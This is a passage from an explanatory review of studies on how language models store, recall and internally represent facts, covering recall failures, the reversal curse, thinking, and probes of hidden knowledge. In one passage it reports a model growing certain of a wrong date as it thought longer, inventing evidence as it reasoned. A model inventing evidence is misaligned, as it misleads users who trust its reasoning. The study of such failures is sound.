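Four questions test knowledge without showing the passage. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions ask for the band. One question in each pair stays close to Wikipedia's wording, and the other is more conversational. A model *knows* a fact only if it passes all four, and it *recalls* a fact if it both encodes and knows it. The last four of the ten tasks use multiple-choice versions of these questions to test recognition rather than recall.

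The researchers collected eight answers to every question, with and without thinking, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade them. A model passed a question if it gave more clearly right answers than clearly wrong ones. The researchers turned thinking off in the encoding tasks to make a model less likely to work out a fact it had not stored.

### Five profiles

Each fact has one of five profiles, based on both encoding and knowledge. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile in four of the models.

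| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
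| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Gemini 3 Pro encoded but did not directly recall 26% of the facts, and thinking reduced this figure to 11%. For GPT-5, thinking reduced it from 34% to 12%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main obstacle to accurate answers in such models.

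They also conclude, from Google's Gemma 3 family, that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve its recall, although their own figures suggest that recall does improve. The 1-billion-parameter model directly recalled about 6% of the facts it encoded, compared with 24% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 37% for the 12-billion one and 47% for the 27-billion one. Recall failures still became more common overall, because the larger models stored many more facts that they could fail to recall.

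### Rare facts

Gemini 3 Pro often fails to recall obscure facts that it has stored. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. The model encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. The gap was 5 points for encoding and 21 points for recall. Models have long done worse on obscure facts, which researchers usually took to mean that the models had not stored them.

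Most of the rare facts that Gemini 3 Pro missed were ones it had stored. But comparing the gaps between rare and popular facts in encoding and in recall understates how much rarity affects storage, because encoding rates close to 100% leave little room for a gap. The model's rate of encoding failure was 11 times as high for rare facts as for popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%), while its rate of recall failure was only 2.4 times as high.

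### The reversal curse

A model that has learned a fact in one direction often cannot answer a question that runs the other way. Lukas Berglund and colleagues documented this failure, known as the reversal curse. Under the definition in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), the training text links A to B by some relation, and the reverse question gives B and asks for A by the inverse relation. Swapping the words does not always produce a valid reversal. "Paris is a city" does not imply that a city is Paris, so a model that rejects the swapped sentence has made no mistake.

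The effect is clearest with invented facts, because researchers can control what a model reads about them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'". They then gave the description and asked for the name. After ordinary next-token training, the models got close to 0% of these reverse questions right, even though they had seen many other facts in both directions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training on forward facts alone builds up the weights for forward questions but leaves those needed for reverse questions at zero.

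The reversal curse is much milder with real facts and large models. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. The gap is probably smaller because many texts mention the same real fact, some of them in the reverse order. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but in multiple choice, nine did better on reverse questions and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues therefore describe the reversal curse, in a summary from August 2026, as a problem of recall, in which the model has the link between the two things but cannot produce the answer from the reverse question.

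The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Suppose a model has only learned to recall Paterson when given the band name Love and Money. It cannot name the band when asked which one Paterson formed. But if "Love and Money" is among the options, it can recall that Paterson was the band's bassist and choose correctly, without having stored any link from Paterson to the band.

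Coda-Forno and colleagues also found signs that models store a fact and its reverse separately. They largely overcame the reversal curse by hiding parts of the training statements and training the models to fill them in. For the invented celebrities, reverse accuracy rose to 86% in one type of model and 45% in another. It stayed at 0% if the training never hid the name that the reverse question asked for. Even in the successful models, the hidden states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. A probe could not distinguish pairs made up of a fact and its reverse from some other pairs, such as pairs of unrelated facts in one type of model. The probe could detect only linear relationships, so it may have missed a more complicated link.

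If large models also store the two directions separately, some failures on reverse questions are really encoding failures. The encoding tasks would not detect this, because they only test the direction used in the Wikipedia article. Elhelo and colleagues found evidence that storage is partly separate for different question formats, which raises the same problem.

### Does the wording of the question matter?

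Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that followed Wikipedia's wording and conversational ones in any of 104 tests, after correcting for the number of tests. The tests compared four pairs of question types in each of the 13 models, with and without thinking.

Other studies have found that models are sensitive to wording, but some of that sensitivity came from the scoring. Here a second model read each full answer, so an unusual phrasing was less likely to count as an error. The tests also compared overall success rates, which can stay the same even when rewording changes which facts a model gets right, as Hua and colleagues found with different templates. With only two wordings and a strict correction, they could also have missed a difference of a couple of points.

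Calderon and colleagues argue that recall gets harder as a question moves away from the conditions in which the model learned the fact. If so, copying Wikipedia's phrases ought to help, but it made no detectable difference. The missing passage and the reversed direction seem to matter much more than the choice of words.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

A model has to pass only one of two tasks to encode a fact, but all four questions to know it. This would create a gap even if the six were equally easy. Suppose a model passes each one with an independent probability of 0.9. The share of facts it encodes and the share it knows would be:

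encoded = 1 − (1 − 0.9)² = 0.99

known = 0.9⁴ = 0.66

GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts but recalled only 62% without thinking, a gap of about 33 points.

In reality, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, which shrinks this effect. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%. It would have passed all four for 61% if success in one direction were independent of success in the other, and for 74% if the two overlapped as much as possible. It actually passed all four for about 65%, which is closer to the figure for independence.

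GPT-5 failed to directly recall 35% of the facts it encoded. If knowing a fact required answering only the two direct questions, it would have failed on 17%, so requiring success in both directions accounts for about half of its recall failures. The 35% figure is therefore not the rate at which GPT-5 gets ordinary questions wrong.

When the researchers tried pass marks other than 50%, including 99%, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts and often failed to recall them. But changing the pass mark does not remove the difference between "at least one" and "all four". A cleaner test would compare the direct question with the same question preceded by the passage, since these differ in little else.

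### Does the passage give the answer away?

The passage might help a model guess a fact it never stored. In the Love and Money example, the passage gives the band's city, the year it formed and the names of three other members, which narrows down who the bassist could be. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. Their instructions for choosing facts ruled out, for example, "South Africa" as the ending of a sentence about an airline based in Johannesburg. Three further checks removed almost two-thirds of the candidates. A model made all these judgements, although people reviewed some of the final questions.

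The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, saw the same passages and passed at least one encoding task for only 14% of the facts, so most of the answers were not obvious from the text. GPT-5 could still have guessed some answers, since a stronger model could make better guesses from the same clues.

A model might also complete a passage because it has memorised the text, much as a person can finish a line of a song without having thought about what it means. This would count as encoding, because the model has stored the words in some form, but they might be of little use for answering a question, even with better prompting.

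### Why does thinking help with a simple fact?

Thinking helped models recall the Wikipedia facts, even though these don't require the intermediate steps that make thinking useful in mathematics. Models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but did not directly recall, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts that they neither encoded nor knew. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20 points for rare facts and by 11 for popular ones. For GPT-5, thinking reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

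The different recovery rates suggest that thinking mostly helps models retrieve facts they have stored. Thinking could instead help them work out the answer from other facts. Working it out would also be harder for facts a model has not encoded, since it may lack the related facts too, so the recovery rates do not rule out this explanation.

Thinking might also just make a model's answers more varied, so that a right one turns up by luck more often. The model would then get more facts right occasionally but not consistently. Models trained to think improved on both measures. The Gemma models, which had no such training and were prompted to reason first, got more facts right occasionally but fewer consistently.

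Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested two explanations for why thinking helps models retrieve facts. One is that it gives the model more computation. If so, even meaningless text should help, because every extra token allows more processing before the answer. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This is how accuracy changed on two sets of factual questions:

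| | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated phrase | 26.2% | 55.4% |

Thinking mode alone could have helped the model, so the researchers also tried writing the phrase just once. This worked less well than the full-length version, which suggests that the extra computation mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased with filler length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

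The other explanation is that a model's thinking brings up related facts, which make the answer easier to retrieve. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but got it right when it listed the kings in order while thinking. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed statements that gave the answer, and asked the question again with thinking off and the remaining facts in the prompt. The model again named the right king, but it failed when filler of the same length replaced the facts.

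On both sets of questions, lists of related facts helped considerably more than filler of equal length. They still helped more after the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, though the benefit was smaller.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that related facts account for most of the benefit of thinking, but they mainly measured whether at least one of up to 100 attempts was right. When only a single answer counted, meaningless filler did almost as well as real thinking. Real thinking scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, with a few questions excluded. Extra computation may therefore matter more, relative to related facts, when a model gets only one attempt.

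Telling a model to think raises its accuracy only slightly if it already does so. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added "think step-by-step" to factual questions for four such models, and accuracy rose by an average of 0.8 points across two tests. Preventing thinking altogether, which they could do in three of the models, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.9 points.

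Training helped more than the instruction did. Ma and Hewitt rewarded one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, for correct answers to trivia questions. Its accuracy on new questions from the same collection rose from 60% to 70%, and it gained 0.6 to 4.2 points on four other tests. Its reasoning became only slightly longer, and the researchers did not find it consistently better. Reasoning can evidently help a model recall a fact even when it isn't a good argument for that fact.

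### When does thinking introduce errors?

The facts a model brings up while thinking may be false. Gekhman and colleagues had another model check them with web searches. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41% of the time when all the checked facts were true, and 26% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71% and 32%. Hard questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, which would exaggerate the difference. A smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

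Choosing only attempts whose facts were all true would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. Someone who can look up those facts could usually look up the answer instead, so this method may be more useful for training models than for answering a particular question.

Thinking for longer can also make a model answer when it should have declined. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how long 14 models thought about factual questions. They told most of the models to answer only when sure. For most models, more thinking did not consistently improve accuracy. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-OSS-20B got wrong rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case, it went from "maybe in 2005" to near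 certainty about the same wrong date, inventing evidence as it reasoned.

Longer thinking had the opposite effect on Grok-3 mini, reducing its errors. But in 93% of the SimpleQA cases where it avoided an error, it declined to answer instead of answering correctly. In both models, longer thinking mainly changed how often they attempted an answer.

These results do not contradict the benefits that Calderon and colleagues found. They compared thinking with no thinking, while Zhao and colleagues mostly compared longer thinking with shorter thinking. Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for a limit. Without outside sources, thinking cannot add information about the answer that the model does not already have. If a question has *m* equally likely answers and the model has an amount of information *I* about which is right, then

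chance of error ≥ 1 − (*I* + log 2) / log *m*

If there are 1,000 possible answers and the model has no information about which is right, it must be wrong at least 90% of the time, however long it thinks. If it has stored the fact, *I* is large and the formula allows a much lower error rate, so thinking could help a lot.

A search tool lets a model add information as it thinks. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with and without search on questions about hard-to-find facts. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41% to 53% and halved the share of wrong answers. Without search, nearly 20 times as much thinking left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

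## Do a model's internal states hold correct answers that its outputs miss?

In several experiments, a probe on a model's hidden states identified correct answers more reliably than the model's own outputs did. Orgad and colleagues (2025) reported in *LLMs Know More than They Show* that models may encode the right answer to a question and still consistently generate a wrong one. The strength of such evidence depends on the baseline. A probe can easily outperform a single written answer, but outperforming the best use of the model's token probabilities is harder, and nobody can compare a probe with every prompt that might have drawn out the correct answer.

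### The share of pairs in the right order

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues gave hidden knowledge a definition that researchers can calculate. For each question, they collect plausible answers and sort them into correct and incorrect ones. They then give every answer a score and compare each correct answer with each incorrect one. K is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

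K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct-incorrect pairs)

K is 1 when every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and random scores give about 0.5. A tie counts as a failure. The full definition also averages K over all phrasings of the question.

K resembles AUROC, but researchers usually calculate AUROC across a whole dataset, while K compares only answers to the same question. A probe that has learned only which questions a model finds easy would have a good AUROC, because it would score answers to easy questions, which are mostly right, above answers to hard ones. It would get no credit under K, because it would score all answers to the same question alike.

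An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

Gekhman and colleagues compared three external scores with an internal one. The first was the probability that the model would generate the answer, and the second adjusted that probability for length, since longer answers tend to be less probable. The third, P(True), was the probability that the model would answer "A" when asked whether a proposed answer was correct (A) or incorrect (B). The internal score came from a probe on the hidden state after the model had processed the question and a proposed answer.

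The first two scores measure how readily the model would generate the answer unaided, while P(True) measures how well it can verify an answer it is given. The probe also works on a given answer, so P(True) is the fairest score to compare it with.

### Who made the Volvo B58?

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The reference answer was Volvo Buses, and Volvo also counted as correct. The question is harder than it looks, because BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model:

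| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. Generation probability ranks Volvo above every wrong answer except BMW but ranks Volvo Buses last, so K is 3/8, or 2/8 after adjusting for length. P(True) ranks Volvo Buses above three wrong answers and ties it with BMW Group, and it ranks Volvo above two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

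The probe achieved a perfect K even though it would have labelled all six answers wrong at the usual cut-off of 0.5. Its highest score was 0.465, and it scored Volvo only slightly higher than BMW Group (0.080 against 0.065).

The model never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet that answer tied for the highest P(True) score. Much of the knowledge missing from the model's answers could therefore be obtained from its outputs by proposing the right company and asking the model about it.

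### How large was the gap?

The full study used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. About 1,700 questions were about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which label represents a musician. Gekhman and colleagues chose these subjects because the questions have a single answer that is hard to guess. Each model gave one answer by greedy decoding and 1,000 more by random sampling. Another model graded the answers, and its accuracy was above 99% in a manual check of 1,080 of them. For 64% of questions, the reference answer was missing from the samples, so the researchers added it to the candidate answers.

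The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and subject. Its average lead over the best external score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These leads are relative, so a probe with a K of 0.7 leads an external score with a K of 0.5 by 40%. The 40% average therefore does not mean that 40% of what a model knows is hidden.

P(True) was the best external score every time, so the models were better at verifying answers than at generating them. Llama's probe led P(True) by only a small margin, mainly because P(True) did well, and it led the two generation scores by much more. People are similarly better at recognising answers than at recalling them, though this advantage nearly vanished when the wrong options were plausible.

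If the probe can identify correct answers, it should also help the model give them. The researchers tested this by using different scores to choose one of the 1,000 samples. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, without choosing among samples | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| Most probable sample | 22.3% |
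| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

Using the probe to choose answers improved on greedy decoding by only 2.5 points. K counts every pair in which a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, but the probe chooses correctly only if the top-scoring answer is correct. If the only correct answer scores higher than 19 of 20 wrong ones, K is 0.95, but the probe still chooses the remaining wrong answer.

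### Correct answers that the model never generated

For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. The share fell to 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues counted only questions where no sample contained a correct answer in any wording and the reference answer had a probability below 1%.

These answers were very improbable under the prompt used. An answer with a probability of one in 200 has a more than 99% chance of turning up at least once in 1,000 independent samples. Finding these answers by sampling more would therefore take a lot of compute. Adding the reference answers raised the accuracy of the probe's choices from 23.7% to 32.0%, but this helps only someone who can already propose the right answer.

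The probe recognised such an answer among a limited set of candidates, most of which the model had produced. Recognising a spouse's name in a list is weaker knowledge than being able to supply it, so the paper's term "perfectly known" is too strong.

### Two probes on the same hidden state

Multiple-choice questions list the correct answer among the options, so the model doesn't have to generate it. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) tested whether a gap remains between what the model knows internally and what it chooses. They trained two probes on the hidden state from just before the model gives its choice. The knowledge probe predicts which option is correct, and the prediction probe predicts which option the model will choose. A gap appears when the knowledge probe picks the correct option and the prediction probe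 picks a different one.

The prediction probes often exceeded 90% accuracy, so the hidden states contained the answer the model was about to choose. The table shows each model's own accuracy and how many percentage points the knowledge probe added.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Probe's gain | Qwen2.5-7B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7 | +19.6 | 58.8 | +21.3 |
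| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 59.9 | +29.3 | 83.2 | +9.3 |
| BBQ-Religion | 67.6 | +10.6 | 79.6 | +0.7 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 32.6 | +4.1 | 47.8 | +2.5 |
| MMLU humanities | 58.6 | +3.4 | 59.9 | +2.6 |
| MMLU science and mathematics | 54.7 | +0.2 | 65.2 | +0.2 |
| MMLU social sciences | 74.0 | −0.6 | 78.8 | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.0 | +0.2 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 75.7 | 0.0 | 72.3 | −0.3 |

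On most of the knowledge tests, the probe found almost no correct answers that the model's choice had missed. Together with the strong results for P(True), this suggests that models often fail to generate facts they know, but less often fail to recognize them when shown the answer. The two studies used different questions and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The large gains came on tests of misconceptions and stereotypes. About half of the BBQ questions don't give enough information to answer, so the correct choice is that nobody can tell. Llama chose that option 13% to 27% of the time, while its probes chose it 38% to 51% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that a tendency to give definite answers overrides what the models encode.

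They also compared the directions that the two probes read in the hidden states. In late layers, these directions were nearly at right angles, about as unrelated as randomly chosen ones. For Llama, tests with larger angles had larger gaps between the knowledge the probes detected and the model's choices, with a rank correlation of 0.98 across eight tests. The correlation for Qwen was 0.62 and not statistically significant.

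### Changing the answer with KAPPA

Park and colleagues then tried to make the models act on what the knowledge probe had found. Their method, KAPPA, edits the hidden state while the model runs. It calculates the two probes' scores for each option, then makes the smallest change that brings the prediction scores into line with the knowledge scores. For a single option, and leaving out constant terms, the step is

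h′ = h + w(k − p) / |w|²

where h is the hidden state, w is the direction that the prediction probe reads, p is the prediction score and k is the knowledge score.

For example, if a two-number hidden state is (−1, 2), and the prediction probe reads the first number and the knowledge probe the second, the model leans against an option that the knowledge probe favours. KAPPA changes the state to (2, 2), so that both scores favour the option. The main experiments made this edit stronger by first multiplying the knowledge scores by 10 or 30. KAPPA edits the state at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generates.

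Editing six layers raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5% on TruthfulQA and from 59.9% to 76.8% on BBQ-Age. Qwen2.5-7B improved less on TruthfulQA, from 58.8% to 64.1%. The larger Qwen3-32B scored 79.5% on TruthfulQA, still 9.6 points below its probe, and a strong single-layer edit raised its score to 84.0%.

An intervention like this partly answers Belinkov's worry that a probe may find information the model never uses, since it shows that changing the hidden state can lead later layers to produce a better answer. But KAPPA writes the knowledge probe's prediction into the hidden state regardless of what that prediction is based on, so if the probe has learned a shortcut, the model's answers will follow it. On GSM8k, the knowledge probe for Qwen3-14B was less accurate than the model itself (56.6% against 63.5%), and KAPPA lowered the model's accuracy to between 53.0% and 61.3%, depending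 on how many layers it edited.

Interventions don't always work, even when the probe is good. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on clinical cases written by physicians. A probe separated hazardous cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model flagged only 45.1% of the hazards in its written answers, and interventions on its internals could not correct the errors. The paper's description of this as a 53-point gap is misleading because the detection rate depends on a cut-off and AUROC does not. A model could rank the cases almost perfectly and still miss half of the hazards if it flagged only the most obvious ones.

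### What do the labels teach the probe?

Researchers train a probe on examples marked correct or incorrect, an advantage the model's outputs lack. The probe in *Inside-Out* learned from 2,000 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, while the P(True) prompt contained no examples. Some of the probe's lead could come from this training.

Training probably did not teach the probe the facts themselves. Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training set, and for marriages they also made sure that no person asked about in one set was an answer in the other. Learning the spouses of 500 people does not reveal who married anyone outside those couples. The probe also did almost as well with half the training questions.

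However, a probe can learn from its labels what the researchers count as correct. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to classify requests by whether they need outside information, need calculation or would change something in the world. The probes got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 requests, and the models themselves did much worse when asked to classify the requests in words. But the labelling rules include conventions that are hard to guess, such as counting "Find a hotel" as changing nothing even if the user means to book one. The probes could learn these conventions from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models' prompts gave only four examples.

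The BBQ results may have a similar explanation. A probe can learn from the labels that "not enough information" is often the right answer, while the model was only instructed to choose the correct or best option. The gap might therefore reflect what the probe learned about how much evidence an answer needs, as well as knowledge that the model failed to use.

A fair test would give the outputs some of the same help. Villuri and colleagues did this for the 0.6-billion-parameter model that answered YES to every logic problem. Four worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, as much as choosing a better cut-off from labelled data did. The examples mostly shifted the model's YES and NO logits so that the invalid conclusions fell on the NO side. They hardly changed how well those logits ranked the problems.

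They conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. The probe's lead over the logits in AUROC fell from 0.08 in the smallest model to 0.01 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Some of the remaining hidden knowledge was real, since a probe gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 problems that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong.

A badly placed cut-off cannot explain the results in *Inside-Out*, though, because K depends only on the order of the answers' scores, and adding the same amount to every score leaves that order unchanged. A bias in the outputs could explain the results only if it favoured some answers over others, such as a general preference for BMW over Volvo. Labelled examples might correct that bias too, but Gekhman and colleagues did not test a trained external score.

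Their definition allows an internal score to be trained on labels, provided the training excludes the facts being tested. The same rule allows trained external scores, and a model has hidden knowledge only if the internal score exceeds every external one. Beating three untrained external scores is good evidence for a gap, but it does not fully meet the definition.

Gekhman and colleagues did guard against training a probe to detect unfamiliar questions instead of wrong answers. This could happen because correct answers mostly come from questions familiar to the model, and incorrect ones from unfamiliar questions. They therefore trained mainly on questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding. For each one, they sampled more answers at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, until the model also gave a wrong answer.

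*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a precaution matters. The researchers trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on a different model's hidden states generally did about as well as probes on the model's own, probably because models tend to find the same questions hard. On questions that only one of the two models got right, probes on a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for facts but none for mathematics. Much of a model's apparent private knowledge of its own errors is therefore information about the question. K avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same question.

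### Can a probe tell right answers by their style?

The probe might also learn how correct answers tend to be written. TruthfulQA, where Park and colleagues found gains of about 20 points in both models, is especially vulnerable to this. Its false answers repeat popular misconceptions, and many of its true answers deny them. According to *Judging by the Cover* (2026), 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. On the newer two-option version of the test, a classifier correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false using only six features of their style, such as length and hedging, without seeing the questions.

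The older multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA contained stronger clues. In the forum post *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) calculated that simple rules could in theory score 79.6% with the question hidden. Park and colleagues' probes scored 76.3% and 80.1%. These figures are not directly comparable, because Park and colleagues cut the questions down to four options, which changes some of the clues. Still, the 79.6% figure shows that a high score on this test does not require knowing any facts.

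In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the test's creators replied that models did not seem to be exploiting such shortcuts much in 2021 and 2022, and offered a version with better-matched pairs of answers. This is reassuring about the scores of models tested without training on it, but less so about a probe, which learns from labelled answers and will use any regularity that helps predict the labels.

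Park and colleagues did not report how well a classifier could do using only the options. Some of their results are consistent with each probe having partly learned patterns specific to its own dataset. KAPPA often failed to help or did harm when they trained the probes on one test and applied them to another. They interpret this as evidence that different skills use different directions in the hidden states, and transfer did work better between similar tests. For example, probes trained on TruthfulQA raised agreement between the model and the knowledge probe on BBQ-Age by 5.7 points.

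KAPPA also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2% when the model answered in its own words. The model saw no answer options, so clues in the options cannot directly explain the gain. The gain could still come from a learned push towards denial or caution, since both tend to be right on this test.

Results vary among studies that control for style. Villuri and colleagues asked small models to write out logical conclusions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the text predicted correctness better than the hidden states did (an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.82 under strict marking). Many of the wrong answers were fragments, so their errors were easy to see. But when Choo and colleagues wrote requests with misleading wording, their probes beat the best text-only classifier by 20 to 24 points.

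The answers in *Inside-Out* were short names, which leave less room for differences in style. But every correct answer in the probe's training set matched a reference answer exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which can produce odd text. The probe might have learned to score tidy names higher, which would help it pick out the reference answers that the researchers added. A classifier given only the text would test this, but Gekhman and colleagues do not report one.

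### Would a better prompt have drawn the answer out?

Even a perfect probe would not show that a model was unable to give an answer, because a different prompt might have produced it. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question. They adjusted their instructions until the models gave the right type of answer, such as a person's name, and saw no meaningful differences after that. They acknowledge that a carefully written prompt could do significantly better.

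Their best external score also depended on a single layout, in which A meant correct and B meant incorrect. In the logic test, switching from YES and NO to arbitrary letters almost completely reversed one model's ranking. Trying P(True) with words instead of letters, and with the options in the other order, would be an easy way to find out how much of the gap comes from the format.

Park and colleagues screened 32 formats, combining different instructions, option symbols and answer layouts. They chose the one that spread the model's answers most evenly across the options, to rule out a preference for one position or letter. Such a preference is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the most even format is not necessarily the one that brings out the most knowledge.

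Their own figures for Qwen2.5-7B show how much a change of format can do:

| Test | Multiple choice | Knowledge probe | Answer in its own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 47.8% | 50.3% | 91.6% |
| BBQ-Age | 83.2% | 92.5% | 89.7% |

On BBQ-Age, removing the answer options raised accuracy about two-thirds as much as reading the hidden states did. On GSM8k, removing the options helped far more than reading the hidden states. When the model had to choose immediately, a probe on its hidden state before the choice recovered few correct answers that the choice had missed. Yet the model could solve nearly all the problems when it answered freely, presumably because it could write out its working.

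The solutions behind the GSM8k result may not have existed in any form before the model began, because working through a problem creates new hidden states. A probe measures what the model has computed by a certain point, while a prompt that allows thinking changes what it computes next. Thinking also raised the accuracy of the smallest model in Villuri and colleagues' logic test to 90%, matching the accuracy of a probe on its hidden states without thinking.

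When a better context improves a model's answers about simple facts, it is more likely to be helping the model retrieve something it had stored. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered a much larger share of the facts that models had stored but did not directly recall than of the facts they had not stored. Gekhman and colleagues report in *Thinking to Recall* that thinking lets models produce correct answers that are otherwise practically unreachable. *Inside-Out* tested models without thinking, and some answers never appeared in its 1,000 samples. Nobody has reported whether thinking would let the models produce those answers too.

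Some correct answers that a model fails to give can be found without a new prompt. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* found that when a model's written answer is wrong or "unsure", the correct answer is often among its high-probability candidates. Such knowledge is not hidden under the definition in *Inside-Out*, because the token probabilities reveal it.

Under that definition, hidden knowledge depends on the formats researchers have tried as well as on the model. A prompt that gets better scores from the outputs would shrink the 40% gap without changing the model's parameters, and a better probe would widen it.

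## Does the form of the prompt change how a model represents truth?

Researchers usually train truth probes on one kind of text, such as short bare statements, and these probes sometimes fail on other kinds of prompts. The model's hidden states may no longer separate true statements from false ones, or they may separate them along a different direction that the old probe does not measure. Researchers can test which has happened by training a new probe on the new prompts.

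Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. In the original format, true statements are at (1, 0) and false ones are at (−1, 0), so a probe learns to use the first number as its score. The table shows how well that probe and a retrained one would do if a new format moved the statements.

| Effect of the new format | True statements | False statements | Old probe's AUROC | Retrained probe's AUROC |
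|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shift | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Inversion | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Merger | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After a rotation, the old probe gives every statement a score of 0 and does no better than chance. It does just as badly after a merger, so its accuracy cannot show whether the information is gone. After a shift, it still ranks the statements perfectly, but with a cut-off of 0 it would label all of them true. Only a merger means that the information is gone from the place where the researcher looked, and even then it could still be at another layer or token, or in a pattern too complicated for the probe.

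Researchers also compare truth directions, the directions along which true and false statements separate, by their cosine similarity. This is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Two probes can have a similarity of 0 and still both separate true from false perfectly. For example, if true statements sat at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), one probe could read only the first number and the other only the second. Researchers therefore also need to test whether a probe trained on one form of prompt works on another.

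### Asking whether a statement is correct

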